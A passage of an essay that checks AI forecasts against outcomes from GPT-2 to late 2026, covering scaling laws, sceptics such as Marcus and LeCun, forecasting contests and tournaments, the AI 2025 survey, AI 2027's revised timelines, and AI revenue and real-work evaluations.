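Its report did change some minds. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and Dwarkesh Patel among those who revised their forecasts that month. Patel, one of the better-known doubters in 2025, now expects superintelligence by 2030. This is what should happen if insiders had better information and some of it had just come out. However, Patel also interviewed Paul Christiano that month, a safety researcher and former OpenAI employee who thought AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months, so the conversation, as well as the data, may have influenced him. Many sceptics did not change their forecasts, and those who did mostly already followed AI closely and knew the insiders. A similar shift among LEAP's economists would be stronger evidence that the information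 itself was persuasive.

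## Forecasts from GPT-2 to GPT-4, checked against results

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that people who trusted the trend lines had correctly predicted AI's recent advances. He mostly meant the advances between February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, and March 2023, when it released GPT-4. Believers in scaling and their critics both published predictions during those four years, and many were specific enough to check.

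### What the believers predicted

The most precise prediction came from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They gave formulas for a model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next piece of text. For computing power the formula was

*L* = (3.1 × 10⁸ / *C*)^0.050

where *C* is the computing power used in training, in petaflop/s-days (a thousand trillion calculations a second, kept up for a day). Ten times as much computing power lowers the loss by about 11%.

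The largest model in that study had 1.5 billion parameters. Four months later OpenAI announced GPT-3, which had 175 billion and took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute to train. The January formula gives a loss of 1.76 for that much compute, and the curve OpenAI fitted to the GPT-3 models gives 1.73. The two curves were measured on different test text, so the close match is partly luck, but the trend had clearly held. OpenAI may also have had early results from GPT-3 when it published the formula.

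The paper's practical advice was less successful. "Big models may be more important than big data," it concluded, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits this reasoning with leading to models as large as GPT-3. Under this advice, someone with a hundred times more computing power would make the model about 29 times larger but use only 3.5 times more data. In March 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, which in this case means about ten times each. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, beat a model four times its size trained with the same amount of computing power, because it had learned from more than four times as much text.

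Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss would improve performance on useful language tasks.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen went much further. His 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* argued that fairly simple networks would develop more sophisticated behaviour as they grew, without researchers having to design each ability. He expected further scaling of a hundred to a thousand times, and he was right that it would bring large gains. But he admitted that he had expected the scaling curves to start bending before models reached GPT-3's size. He knew of nobody who had predicted GPT-3's abilities quantitatively, and he wrote "I don't know" when he asked what the next big fall in loss would bring.

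Gwern also mixed up his units. He thought GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, but he had used base-2 logarithms for GPT-2 and natural logarithms for GPT-3. In the same units, the loss fell by about a quarter. The new abilities that impressed him had therefore come from a much smaller improvement in prediction than he believed, which shows how little anyone could infer about abilities from the loss alone.

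Gwern's clearest miss was his forecast of how organisations would respond to GPT-3. He thought it unlikely that GPT-3 would lead many of them to change their research, let alone start an arms race. By February 2023 Microsoft had committed billions of dollars to OpenAI, and Google had hurriedly announced a rival to ChatGPT.

### Kokotajlo's scenario for 2026

In *What 2026 looks like* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo tried to predict what AI would do and how people would respond. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had come true, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued to 2026. In his version of 2022, companies had replaced GPT-3 with models that also learned from images, and had trained some of them further to hold conversations. People enjoyed the chatbots but found them erratic. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, fitted this description well. His prediction about images was slightly early for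 OpenAI, whose first GPT model to accept images was GPT-4.

Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right," but then listed exceptions. Although Kokotajlo believed in scaling, he predicted two events too late. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not materialise.

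Alexander is not a neutral judge, since he helped Kokotajlo write *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo graded his own predictions for Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. A scenario is also easier to grade generously than a list of probabilities, because the grader has to decide which details matter. Still, taking the 2021 essay seriously would have prepared a reader for ChatGPT much better than dismissing it.

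### What the sceptics said models could not do

Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who later bet against Miles Brundage, tested GPT-2 by giving it unfinished sentences to complete. It answered five when he described putting two trophies on a table and adding another, and 24 when he described putting one cookie on each of four plates. In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient in January 2020, he concluded that its knowledge was superficial and unreliable, and that it was time to consider investing in different approaches.

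GPT-3 came out that May, and a blogger who retried some of Marcus's examples found that it handled all of them. In 2022, Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* described a cycle in which a critic finds simple tasks that a model fails and says they require true intelligence, a larger model does them, and the critic finds harder ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat contra Marcus on AI scaling* quotes Marcus's reply that GPT-3 was "genuinely better than GPT-2" but that he saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away.

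His best-known essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, March 2022), argued that scaling was starting to falter on truthfulness, reasoning, common sense and toxic language. When GPT-3 was given a story in which someone added a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, it continued with the person drinking it and dying. The claim about reasoning looked weaker less than four months after the essay appeared, when a Google model raised the record on a difficult mathematics test from about 7% to 50%.

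Marcus did better on truthfulness. When OpenAI released GPT-4 a year later, it warned in the technical report that the model still made up facts and that users should take great care when the stakes were high. GPT-4 made fewer such errors than its predecessors, so scaling was still helping but had not solved the problem. Marcus was also right when he pointed out in 2022 that AI had not replaced any radiologists. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, had said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously do better within five years.

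Whether deep learning "hit a wall" depends on how one reads the title of Marcus's essay. He later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. GPT-4 was not AGI, so its release could not disprove that claim. But most readers in 2022 probably took the title to mean that progress was about to slow, and progress did not slow over the following year.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, made a stronger claim in a podcast interview in January 2022. He thought no text explained that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so a model trained on text would never learn this, however large it became. Aschenbrenner later used the claim as an example of failed scepticism, since GPT-4 could easily answer such questions about a year after the interview. GPT-4 was also trained on images, but ChatGPT's first model was trained on text alone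 and could usually answer them too. The models probably didn't learn the answer from the interview itself, because most of their training text dated from before September 2021. LeCun was wrong about that example, but his broader argument, that AI needs to learn from the physical world to match people, is much harder to test with a chatbot.

The sceptics did not all agree. When Marcus first published his counting examples in 2019, LeCun dismissed them as a quirk of numbers, which nobody had specifically trained GPT-2 on.

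In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that no one was using GPT-3 to answer email or to write an article or legal brief, except to show how well it could imitate one. In March 2023, lawyers in New York filed a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented, and a judge later fined them. The incident counts against Pinker if he meant that people would not trust such a model with their work, and it supports Marcus's earlier claim that such models made things up.

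### Jacob Steinhardt's forecasting contest

Writers of essays choose which predictions to make, and readers choose which to remember. A contest avoids both problems by fixing the questions beforehand. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley whose group had created the MATH test, paid forecasters on the site Hypermind to predict the best AI scores on four tests each June until 2025. These were the first results:

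| Test | What the AI had to do | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Solve problems from mathematics competitions | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Answer exam questions from high school to professional level | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognise what is happening in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognise pictures that someone has altered to mislead it | 70.4% | 66.6% |

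Both language results fell outside the range the forecasters had considered 90% likely. The best MATH score was 6.9% when they made their predictions, and they did not expect it to pass 50% until 2025. Steinhardt had thought even that pace surprisingly fast. Google's model Minerva set the record on the last day that counted. By January 2025 the best score was 94.8%, according to Barnett's (2021) Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*.

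Low pay doesn't seem to explain the failure. Prizes on Hypermind averaged only about $20 per question, but Steinhardt had also paid around $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with an excellent record. Samotsvety put the chance of a score above 50% by 2026 at only about 25%.

The MATH paper had argued that accuracy was rising too slowly with model size for scale alone to be enough, and that researchers would need better methods. Minerva's results partly support this. The model was very large, but Google had also trained it on a great deal of extra mathematical text, had it write out its reasoning, and used the most common of its many answers. This record therefore gives more support to the belief that large models will keep improving as people find better ways to use them than to the belief that size is enough.

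Forecasters did much better in the second year. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) reported scores of 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Both fell comfortably within the ranges he had published in July 2022, and the Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters again forecast far too low a score on MMLU. Their median was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two existing models would already reach about 74%.

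GPT-4 set the MMLU record. Steinhardt made his forecast before OpenAI had finished training GPT-4, and he gave about a 34% chance to a score higher than the one it got. So a person could anticipate such a result without inside information, though it would have helped. One forecaster later mentioned that he had known GPT-4's score many months before the public did, so he did not forecast on the question.

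Steinhardt also tried to explain the 18-point rise on MATH. He guessed that about 11 points came from a larger model, more data and a better balance between the two, and another 8 from training the model on worked solutions. He subtracted one point because the model had seen less specialised mathematics than Minerva.

The MATH and MMLU benchmarks became famous partly because forecasts about them were so wrong. Open Philanthropy (2023), a large funder of AI safety research, examined 69 Metaculus questions about AI that had clear answers by June 2023. Overall, the forecasts did not systematically overestimate or underestimate progress, although this varied by category. A separate 2021 analysis found weak signs that Metaculus forecasters expected AI to advance faster than it did.

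### The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts to predict threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, 38 of which had known answers by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that AI badly surprised both groups. The table gives the chance each group assigned to what happened.

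| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts forecast all four results better than the superforecasters did, but still poorly. A common way to score forecasts is to square the gap between each probability and the outcome, then average the squares, so that 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. By this measure, the superforecasters scored 0.82 and the experts 0.58. Answering 50% every time, which requires no knowledge, would have scored 0.25.

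Each of the four results is two to four times as likely on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters'. If the results were independent, all four together would be about 65 times as likely, but they are closely correlated, so they count as little more than one piece of evidence.

Some of the experts may also have heard about Minerva before their first answers were due. According to Steinhardt, the superforecasters initially gave a 5% chance to a MATH score above 55% in 2024, and raised their forecasts after Minerva came out.

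Over all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. One reason the two groups scored so similarly is that the experts were also more optimistic about climate technology, which made their forecasts there worse. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups greatly overestimated carbon capture, the experts by more. Experts may tend to expect a lot from the technologies they study, and in 2022 that tendency happened to give better answers about AI.

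Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules: assuming no change and extending the current trend. Many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suits both rules. The result gives some support to Aschenbrenner's advice to trust trend lines, but people still have to choose which trend to extend. In 2021, the trend in loss pointed to steady improvement, while the trend in MATH scores against model size suggested that progress would take many years.

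Few participants in the tournament changed their minds, even though the organisers paid them for persuading others, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. In the comments, several participants attributed this to teams of a dozen or so mostly anonymous usernames, replies that could take more than a week, and notes that many people wrote in a hurry. One had wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements properly. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters. A good conversation might have changed more minds than months of written argument did.

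About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts' AI forecasts were closer to the results, even though their meetup attendance might suggest a closed circle. However, the 42% figure covers experts on every subject in the tournament, so it doesn't show which of them made the better AI forecasts.

Forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions was almost unrelated to their beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The longer-range questions are still unresolved. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, which the experts gave a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. AI has already done much better than the Olympiad question required. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) notes that several systems earned perfect scores in July 2026.

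### Believers elsewhere and doubters nearby

OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, risked more on scaling in 2020 than any other organisation, but many of the people who accepted the idea were elsewhere. Jared Kaplan was a physicist at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore when he led the scaling-law study with OpenAI's staff. Kokotajlo worked for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group in London, when he wrote his scenario. The Metaculus crowd, which did best in the second year of Steinhardt's comparison, could take part from anywhere.

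Some people close to San Francisco had doubts. Google Brain, in Mountain View, was less than an hour's drive from OpenAI and had more computing power. Gwern wrote in 2020 that neither Google Brain nor DeepMind believed in scaling the way OpenAI's leaders did, and that both lacked "a vision". Steinhardt's group across the bay in Berkeley expected slow progress on its own mathematics test. Marcus had sold an AI company to Uber, a San Francisco firm, so he was aware of what people there thought.

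Scaling had critics even in the online circles where it was popular. *larger language models may disappoint you*, a LessWrong essay, predicted that bigger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. Its readers had seen the same charts as Gwern's readers. The prediction about reasoning looked poor once models began solving competition mathematics, though the essay also said that people would make wonderful new things with larger models.

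These cases suggest that a forecaster's view of scaling mattered more than where they lived. They don't rule out an effect of location, because neither Steinhardt nor the tournament's organisers published results by city. Ilya Sutskever said that the ideas behind large neural networks already existed, but that people lacked the data, the computing power and the "conviction" that combining them would work. San Francisco may have helped by bringing together people who shared that conviction, which would make it easier for a company to spend millions of dollars testing it. That would explain why GPT-3 came from San Francisco even if the city's residents were no better at prediction, though shared conviction could also have led them to spend as freely on an idea that failed.

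### Choosing the winners afterwards

Once the results are in, it is easy to find people who predicted them correctly. Suppose 200 people each publish ten yes-or-no predictions and decide every answer by tossing a coin. The chance that at least one of them gets nine or more right is 88%, and anyone who does will seem to have remarkable foresight. Kokotajlo's scenario was far more detailed than ten coin tosses, so luck alone is a poor explanation for its accuracy. But he wrote it for a workshop on writing such scenarios, and few people now look up the ones that went wrong.

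He anticipated part of this objection. In *What 2026 looks like* (2021), he wrote that he expected reality to diverge quickly from his story, and he challenged anyone who later held that against him to produce a scenario of their own from 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate. That is a fair standard for judging him, but it doesn't help an outsider who had to decide in 2021 whom to believe.

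Critics at the time had some reason to distrust confident believers. In a 2022 essay, Marcus described earlier AI approaches that had attracted enthusiasm, including expert systems and IBM's Watson, which IBM promoted as a revolution in medicine and later sold off in parts. Each had believers who thought they had recognized its promise early. Comparing scaling's believers with its sceptics leaves out the people who were just as confident in approaches that failed.

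The same bias affects the choice of sceptics. Marcus and LeCun are easy to score because they gave definite examples in public, but many other researchers only expressed disappointment. Gwern (2022), in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, recalls that the consensus about GPT-3 was "A Disappointing Paper", which is not a forecast. Steinhardt also lacked written forecasts from AI experts in 2022, when he suspected from informal hallway conversations that they had underestimated progress even more than his forecasters had. A year later, when he could compare written forecasts, the tournament's AI experts ranked above both its superforecasters and Hypermind. He thought the experts who chose to take part might be better than most, and that people probably think harder when someone will check their answers.

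## Forecasts since GPT-4, checked against results

Forecasters have become better at predicting AI's test scores since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. But they still underestimated what AI would do in mathematics and how much money it would earn, and overestimated how quickly voters and governments would respond to it. Some insiders also expected AI to take over ordinary work sooner than it has.

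### The AI 2025 survey

Around the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people to predict the state of AI a year later. Epoch AI, which helped analyse the answers, counted 421 forecasters. Most had found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040.

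OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, while the survey was open, so two of the tests have two starting scores.

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (a human expert scores 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real faults in software | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
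| OSWorld: simple jobs on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts for the five tests were much closer to the results than those for MATH and MMLU in 2021. The largest error was on hacking, partly because some forecasters thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny. Forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did. Many forecasters had doubted that a model could help a novice much.

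People who expected machines to surpass humans by 2030 tended to predict higher test scores than the other participants. But Epoch AI found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups, though those with longer timelines did very slightly better. People with short timelines should have been more accurate if their views came from a better understanding of AI, and less accurate if they came from friends exaggerating to one another. The difference was too small to support either explanation, so the results for 2025 give an outsider no reason to prefer one group's date for AGI.

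Few real sceptics took part, however. Since 90% of the forecasters expected machines to surpass people by 2040, the survey mostly compared people who expected this within about five years with people who expected it within about fifteen. It could not show how well an economist who expected this in 2080 would have done.

Test scores are also a poor way to settle the disagreement. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, had a median forecast of around 2031 for AGI, while Ege Erdil of Mechanize has argued that it is several decades away. Much of their dispute is about how close an AI with high test scores is to replacing a worker. If both correctly predicted the same scores for 2025, the result wouldn't show which of them was right about AGI.

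Some believers in short timelines did forecast very well. Ajeya Cotra came third. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, its staff members Jonas Vollmer and Thomas Larsen came 10th and 16th out of 413, and Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st. Kokotajlo ranked eighth among the 138 people who answered before the o3 announcement. The staff results cover only those who agreed to share their names.

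### Forecasts that AI overtook

One LEAP forecast was almost met before the survey closed. When panelists began answering in April 2026, the best model could complete software tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. The median expert expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, as the Forecasting Research Institute noted, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

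The time horizon would have to double about every seven months to go from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in a little over eight months. That was roughly its average pace since 2019, measured at 50% success. But Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, puts the pace since 2024 at one doubling every three to four months. The experts seem to have extrapolated from the older, slower trend.

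If the 80% time horizon has doubled every four months since Mythos Preview, it passed the experts' 3.4 hours before the end of May and is now about ten hours. This figure is an extrapolation, and measurements have become less precise. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure as they improved.

Good forecasters inside the field also underestimated progress. In January 2026, when the longest time horizon at 50% success was about five hours, Cotra predicted that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be under 40 hours. By March, METR had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative. METR's estimate was rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to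 66 hours, because it had few tasks long enough to test the newest models.

Equal steps on METR's graph can also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and finds that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. A model's time horizon could therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This makes some of the growth in earlier years less impressive than it looks. Above 30 minutes, the relationship between task length and difficulty is much more regular, so the finding does not explain away the gains of 2026.

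AI's progress in mathematics exceeded expectations by even more. LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. By September 2026 an AI system had solved one with a computer-checked proof. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven.

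A forecast of 60% by 2040 is not wrong just because the event came early. But spreading that 60% evenly over the roughly 15 years to 2040 gives each year a chance of about 4%. The experts probably put more of it in the 2030s and so thought a solution by 2026 very unlikely.

### Musk, Amodei and Aschenbrenner

Some company leaders erred in the other direction. Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and in April 2024 he set a limit of two years. Both predictions failed, because the models of November 2026 were still worse than ordinary employees at ordinary research work. "Smarter" has no agreed test, though, and a model that can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis is smarter than nearly everyone in one respect.

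Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, or by September at the latest. In mid-2026 his company, Anthropic, reported that AI was writing more than 80% of its code. His forecast was therefore off by most of a year at Anthropic, and by more at most other employers, which adopted AI coding later and less eagerly. But AI's share of Anthropic's code had been in the low single digits before early 2025, so anyone who expected slow growth there would have been more wrong than he was.

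AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts both predictions as misses, along with Sam Altman's about AI agents joining the workforce in 2025. Of five settled predictions, it counts only the one about a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as correct. The site focuses on the loudest predictions, which are more likely to be extreme, so one in five is not a fair estimate of insiders' accuracy. The verdict on Altman is also debatable, since he said only that agents might join the workforce, and Andrej Karpathy thought coding agents began to work in December 2025.

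Leopold Aschenbrenner has done better so far. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) covers eight of his predictions. It rates three as on track, one as wrong and two as open, and treats the other two as too distant to grade. The three on track concern the growth of effective compute, the rise in data centre spending, and models outpacing college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026.

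The verdict on spending is easy to accept because Anthropic alone has made $895 billion in commitments. A 2025 audit found rough support for his forecast of how fast effective compute would grow. The verdict on knowledge work is weaker because it relies mainly on test scores, such as GPT-5.4's 83% on a set of office tasks, and results on tests of real work have been worse. The scorecard's author discloses running a website that tracks these verdicts and doing much of the research with Claude.

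One claim in the scorecard makes expert opinion look closer to Aschenbrenner's than it is. The author writes that expert medians for AGI fell from about 2060 to about 2033 in six years, but the scorecard lists 2033 as the Metaculus crowd's date. The AI researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 had a median of 2047. The scorecard gives 2040 for them, but that result covers only the half who answered in years.

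### *AI 2027* and its authors' changing dates

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, is easier to check than most scenarios because it contains dozens of numbers. In the story, AI takes over all programming in early 2027 and superintelligence arrives by the end of that year.

AI Futures Project graded the first part of its *AI 2027* scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each measure, it compared the actual change with the change it had predicted. It had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Overall, the group estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in the scenario.

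That figure depends on how they averaged. They first combined predictions of the same kind, so that seven predictions about computing power would not dominate the other eight. Counting all fifteen equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, so they did not use the most flattering method. They also disclosed an error in a graph of time horizons released alongside the scenario. Real progress was 66% as fast as that graph's curve, but 104% as fast as a central curve from their actual model.

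If progress stayed at 65% of the predicted pace, the 21 months between publication and January 2027 would stretch to about 32. The scenario's 2027 events would then happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had raised the estimated pace to between 70% and 90%.

Their dates have changed a lot over the same period. They forecast when an "automated coder" will arrive, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 at the start of 2026 to mid-2028 by April and November 2027 by August. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the change by April largely to coding agents improving faster than the three forecasters had expected. In August, Halstead's median was January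 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030, though Lifland still gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive after October 2070.

The group revised its forecast again in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as the point when a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance that this would happen before 2029.

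The main reason was METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI itself had multiplied the pace by 1.7, which is five months ahead of the scenario. In the most aggressive version of their model in August, the chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4%. These forecasters had warned of this kind of acceleration for years, but were surprised by how soon it came.

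Kokotajlo's dates moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, as one would hope from someone who follows the evidence. But a median that shifts by two years in eight months is not precise enough to plan a career around. The latest change also depends heavily on one redacted report from METR. Lifland and colleagues wrote quickly, warned of possible errors, and supported their new date with several simple extrapolations ranging from July 2027 to mid-2028. The latest of these used Anthropic employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up, which METR's trials give good reason to distrust.

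### Revenue, real work and the wider economy

AI companies have earned more than almost anyone predicted. Many forecasters in the AI 2025 survey assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8 times, from $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion. The starting figure they received was also out of date, but tripling the correct one would still have given only $19.2 billion.

*AI 2027* predicted that the leading company's revenue would reach $55 billion a year in 2026, and Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $68 billion a year. Aschenbrenner expected AI revenue to reach an annual rate of about $100 billion by mid-2026. He was too early, since OpenAI was at about $25 billion and Anthropic at about $20 billion in the spring. But Anthropic's revenue then more than tripled by the third quarter, so he may have been off by months rather than years.

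High revenue does not show that AI can do a whole job. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, announced that AGI had arrived, according to Latent Space. The model scored 97.6% on the hardest version of FrontierMath. Two months later, Epoch AI tested six models, including the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of employees on any task.

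Epoch graded the work by hand, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two models score almost the same on Epoch's index of test scores. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings. Epoch is one small research organisation, and AI might do better at more routine office work, but Epoch's staff do roughly the work AI would have to do to improve itself.

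METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new tests of AI. Its researchers judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task allows the instant checks that help AI learn programming.

The tasks AI does inside the companies are also much shorter than test-based estimates. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's tests with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At 80% success, the test-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Estimates from the original *AI 2027* curve were more than 110 times either company's figure. Some of this gap may reflect what employees choose to hand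 over, since a person who can check on an AI every hour has little reason to give it a month's work. But the gap is a serious problem for anyone who reads a time horizon as the length of job an AI can do in an office.

The effect on the economy has been small. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, since most of the money went on imports. He put the gain at about 0.6% when he included the stock market boom. Both figures measure the effects of investing in AI, which could be the same even if the technology turned out to be useless. Furman called the signs of higher productivity from using AI "debatable and not large".

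This is compatible with the companies' rapid growth. Anthropic's revenue of $68 billion a year equals only about 0.2% of American GDP, and some of it comes from customers abroad. Dwarkesh Patel has said that AI becomes impressive as fast as people with short timelines expect, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines expect. Productivity fits his rule, though revenue has grown faster than it implies. Economists who expected slow diffusion have so far been more accurate about the economy than insiders who expected a sudden transformation, but many of the insiders' deadlines have not yet passed.

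### Voters, China and open models

People who were right about AI's progress have often been wrong about how others would react to it. In the AI 2025 survey, forecasters expected the share of Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem to rise fivefold, but it rose by about half. *AI 2027* made a similar prediction, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls public attention the biggest error in that forecast. The update argues that the poll was a poor measure, because AI seems much more prominent than a year ago even though the poll result has not changed. A voter can be worried about AI and still name prices or health care as the biggest problem.

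In their scenario, China's government also merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026 and gave priority to acquiring computing power. Neither seems to have happened. Their forecast that Chinese models would trail American ones by about six months was more accurate. An index of test scores put the gap at four months in August, though they suspected it was larger because no Chinese model seemed to match Mythos Preview. The leading American company in the scenario was also secure against criminal gangs and disgruntled employees. The authors do not think Anthropic or OpenAI is that secure.

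Aschenbrenner's clearest mistake was expecting open models to fade as companies locked away their best methods, giving the United States a lasting advantage. Chinese developers instead kept releasing open models, which in mid-2026 were roughly three to six months behind the best American ones, at a fraction of the price. A reader of the scorecard objected that the open models were far behind and that investors clearly believed the leaders were protected. The author replied that investors may be paying for a lead of a few months, but Aschenbrenner's case for treating model weights as state secrets requires a lasting lead.

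These errors suggest an epistemic bubble more than the errors about technology do. People who think about AI every day may assume that presidents and voters will soon do the same. But no one gave the same questions to a comparable group of political scientists, so outsiders might have done no better.

### Predictions that are still open

Many of the best-known predictions cannot be scored until 2027 or later.

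| Deadline | Prediction | Forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | AI is smarter than any human | Musk, who first named 2025 and then 2026 or 2027 |
| End of 2027 | Models can do an AI researcher's job | Aschenbrenner |
| End of 2027 | AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks | Brundage, in his bet with Marcus |
| March 2028 | OpenAI has a true automated AI researcher | Altman, as a company goal |
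| End of 2028 | The US government runs its own AGI project | Aschenbrenner |
| End of 2030 | AGI, with a 50% chance | Hassabis |
| End of 2030 | American white-collar employment is 2% higher than in January 2025 | LEAP's median expert |

An earlier test comes at the end of December 2026. In a central version of the model behind *AI 2027*, AI can by then complete software tasks that take people about three working weeks, or 120 hours, with 80% success. If this time horizon has doubled every four months since May, it will be about 12 hours, a tenth of the forecast.

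Some of the later predictions may never get a clear score. Brundage and Marcus agreed to let judges decide their bet, but nobody has appointed judges to decide whether a machine is smarter than any human. Lifland and colleagues forecast what will happen if companies develop AI as fast as they technically can. If Anthropic and its rivals slow down in 2027 and no superhuman AI researcher appears, sceptics will say the forecast failed, and Lifland and colleagues could reply that its condition was never met.

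## The charge of parochialism and the answers to it

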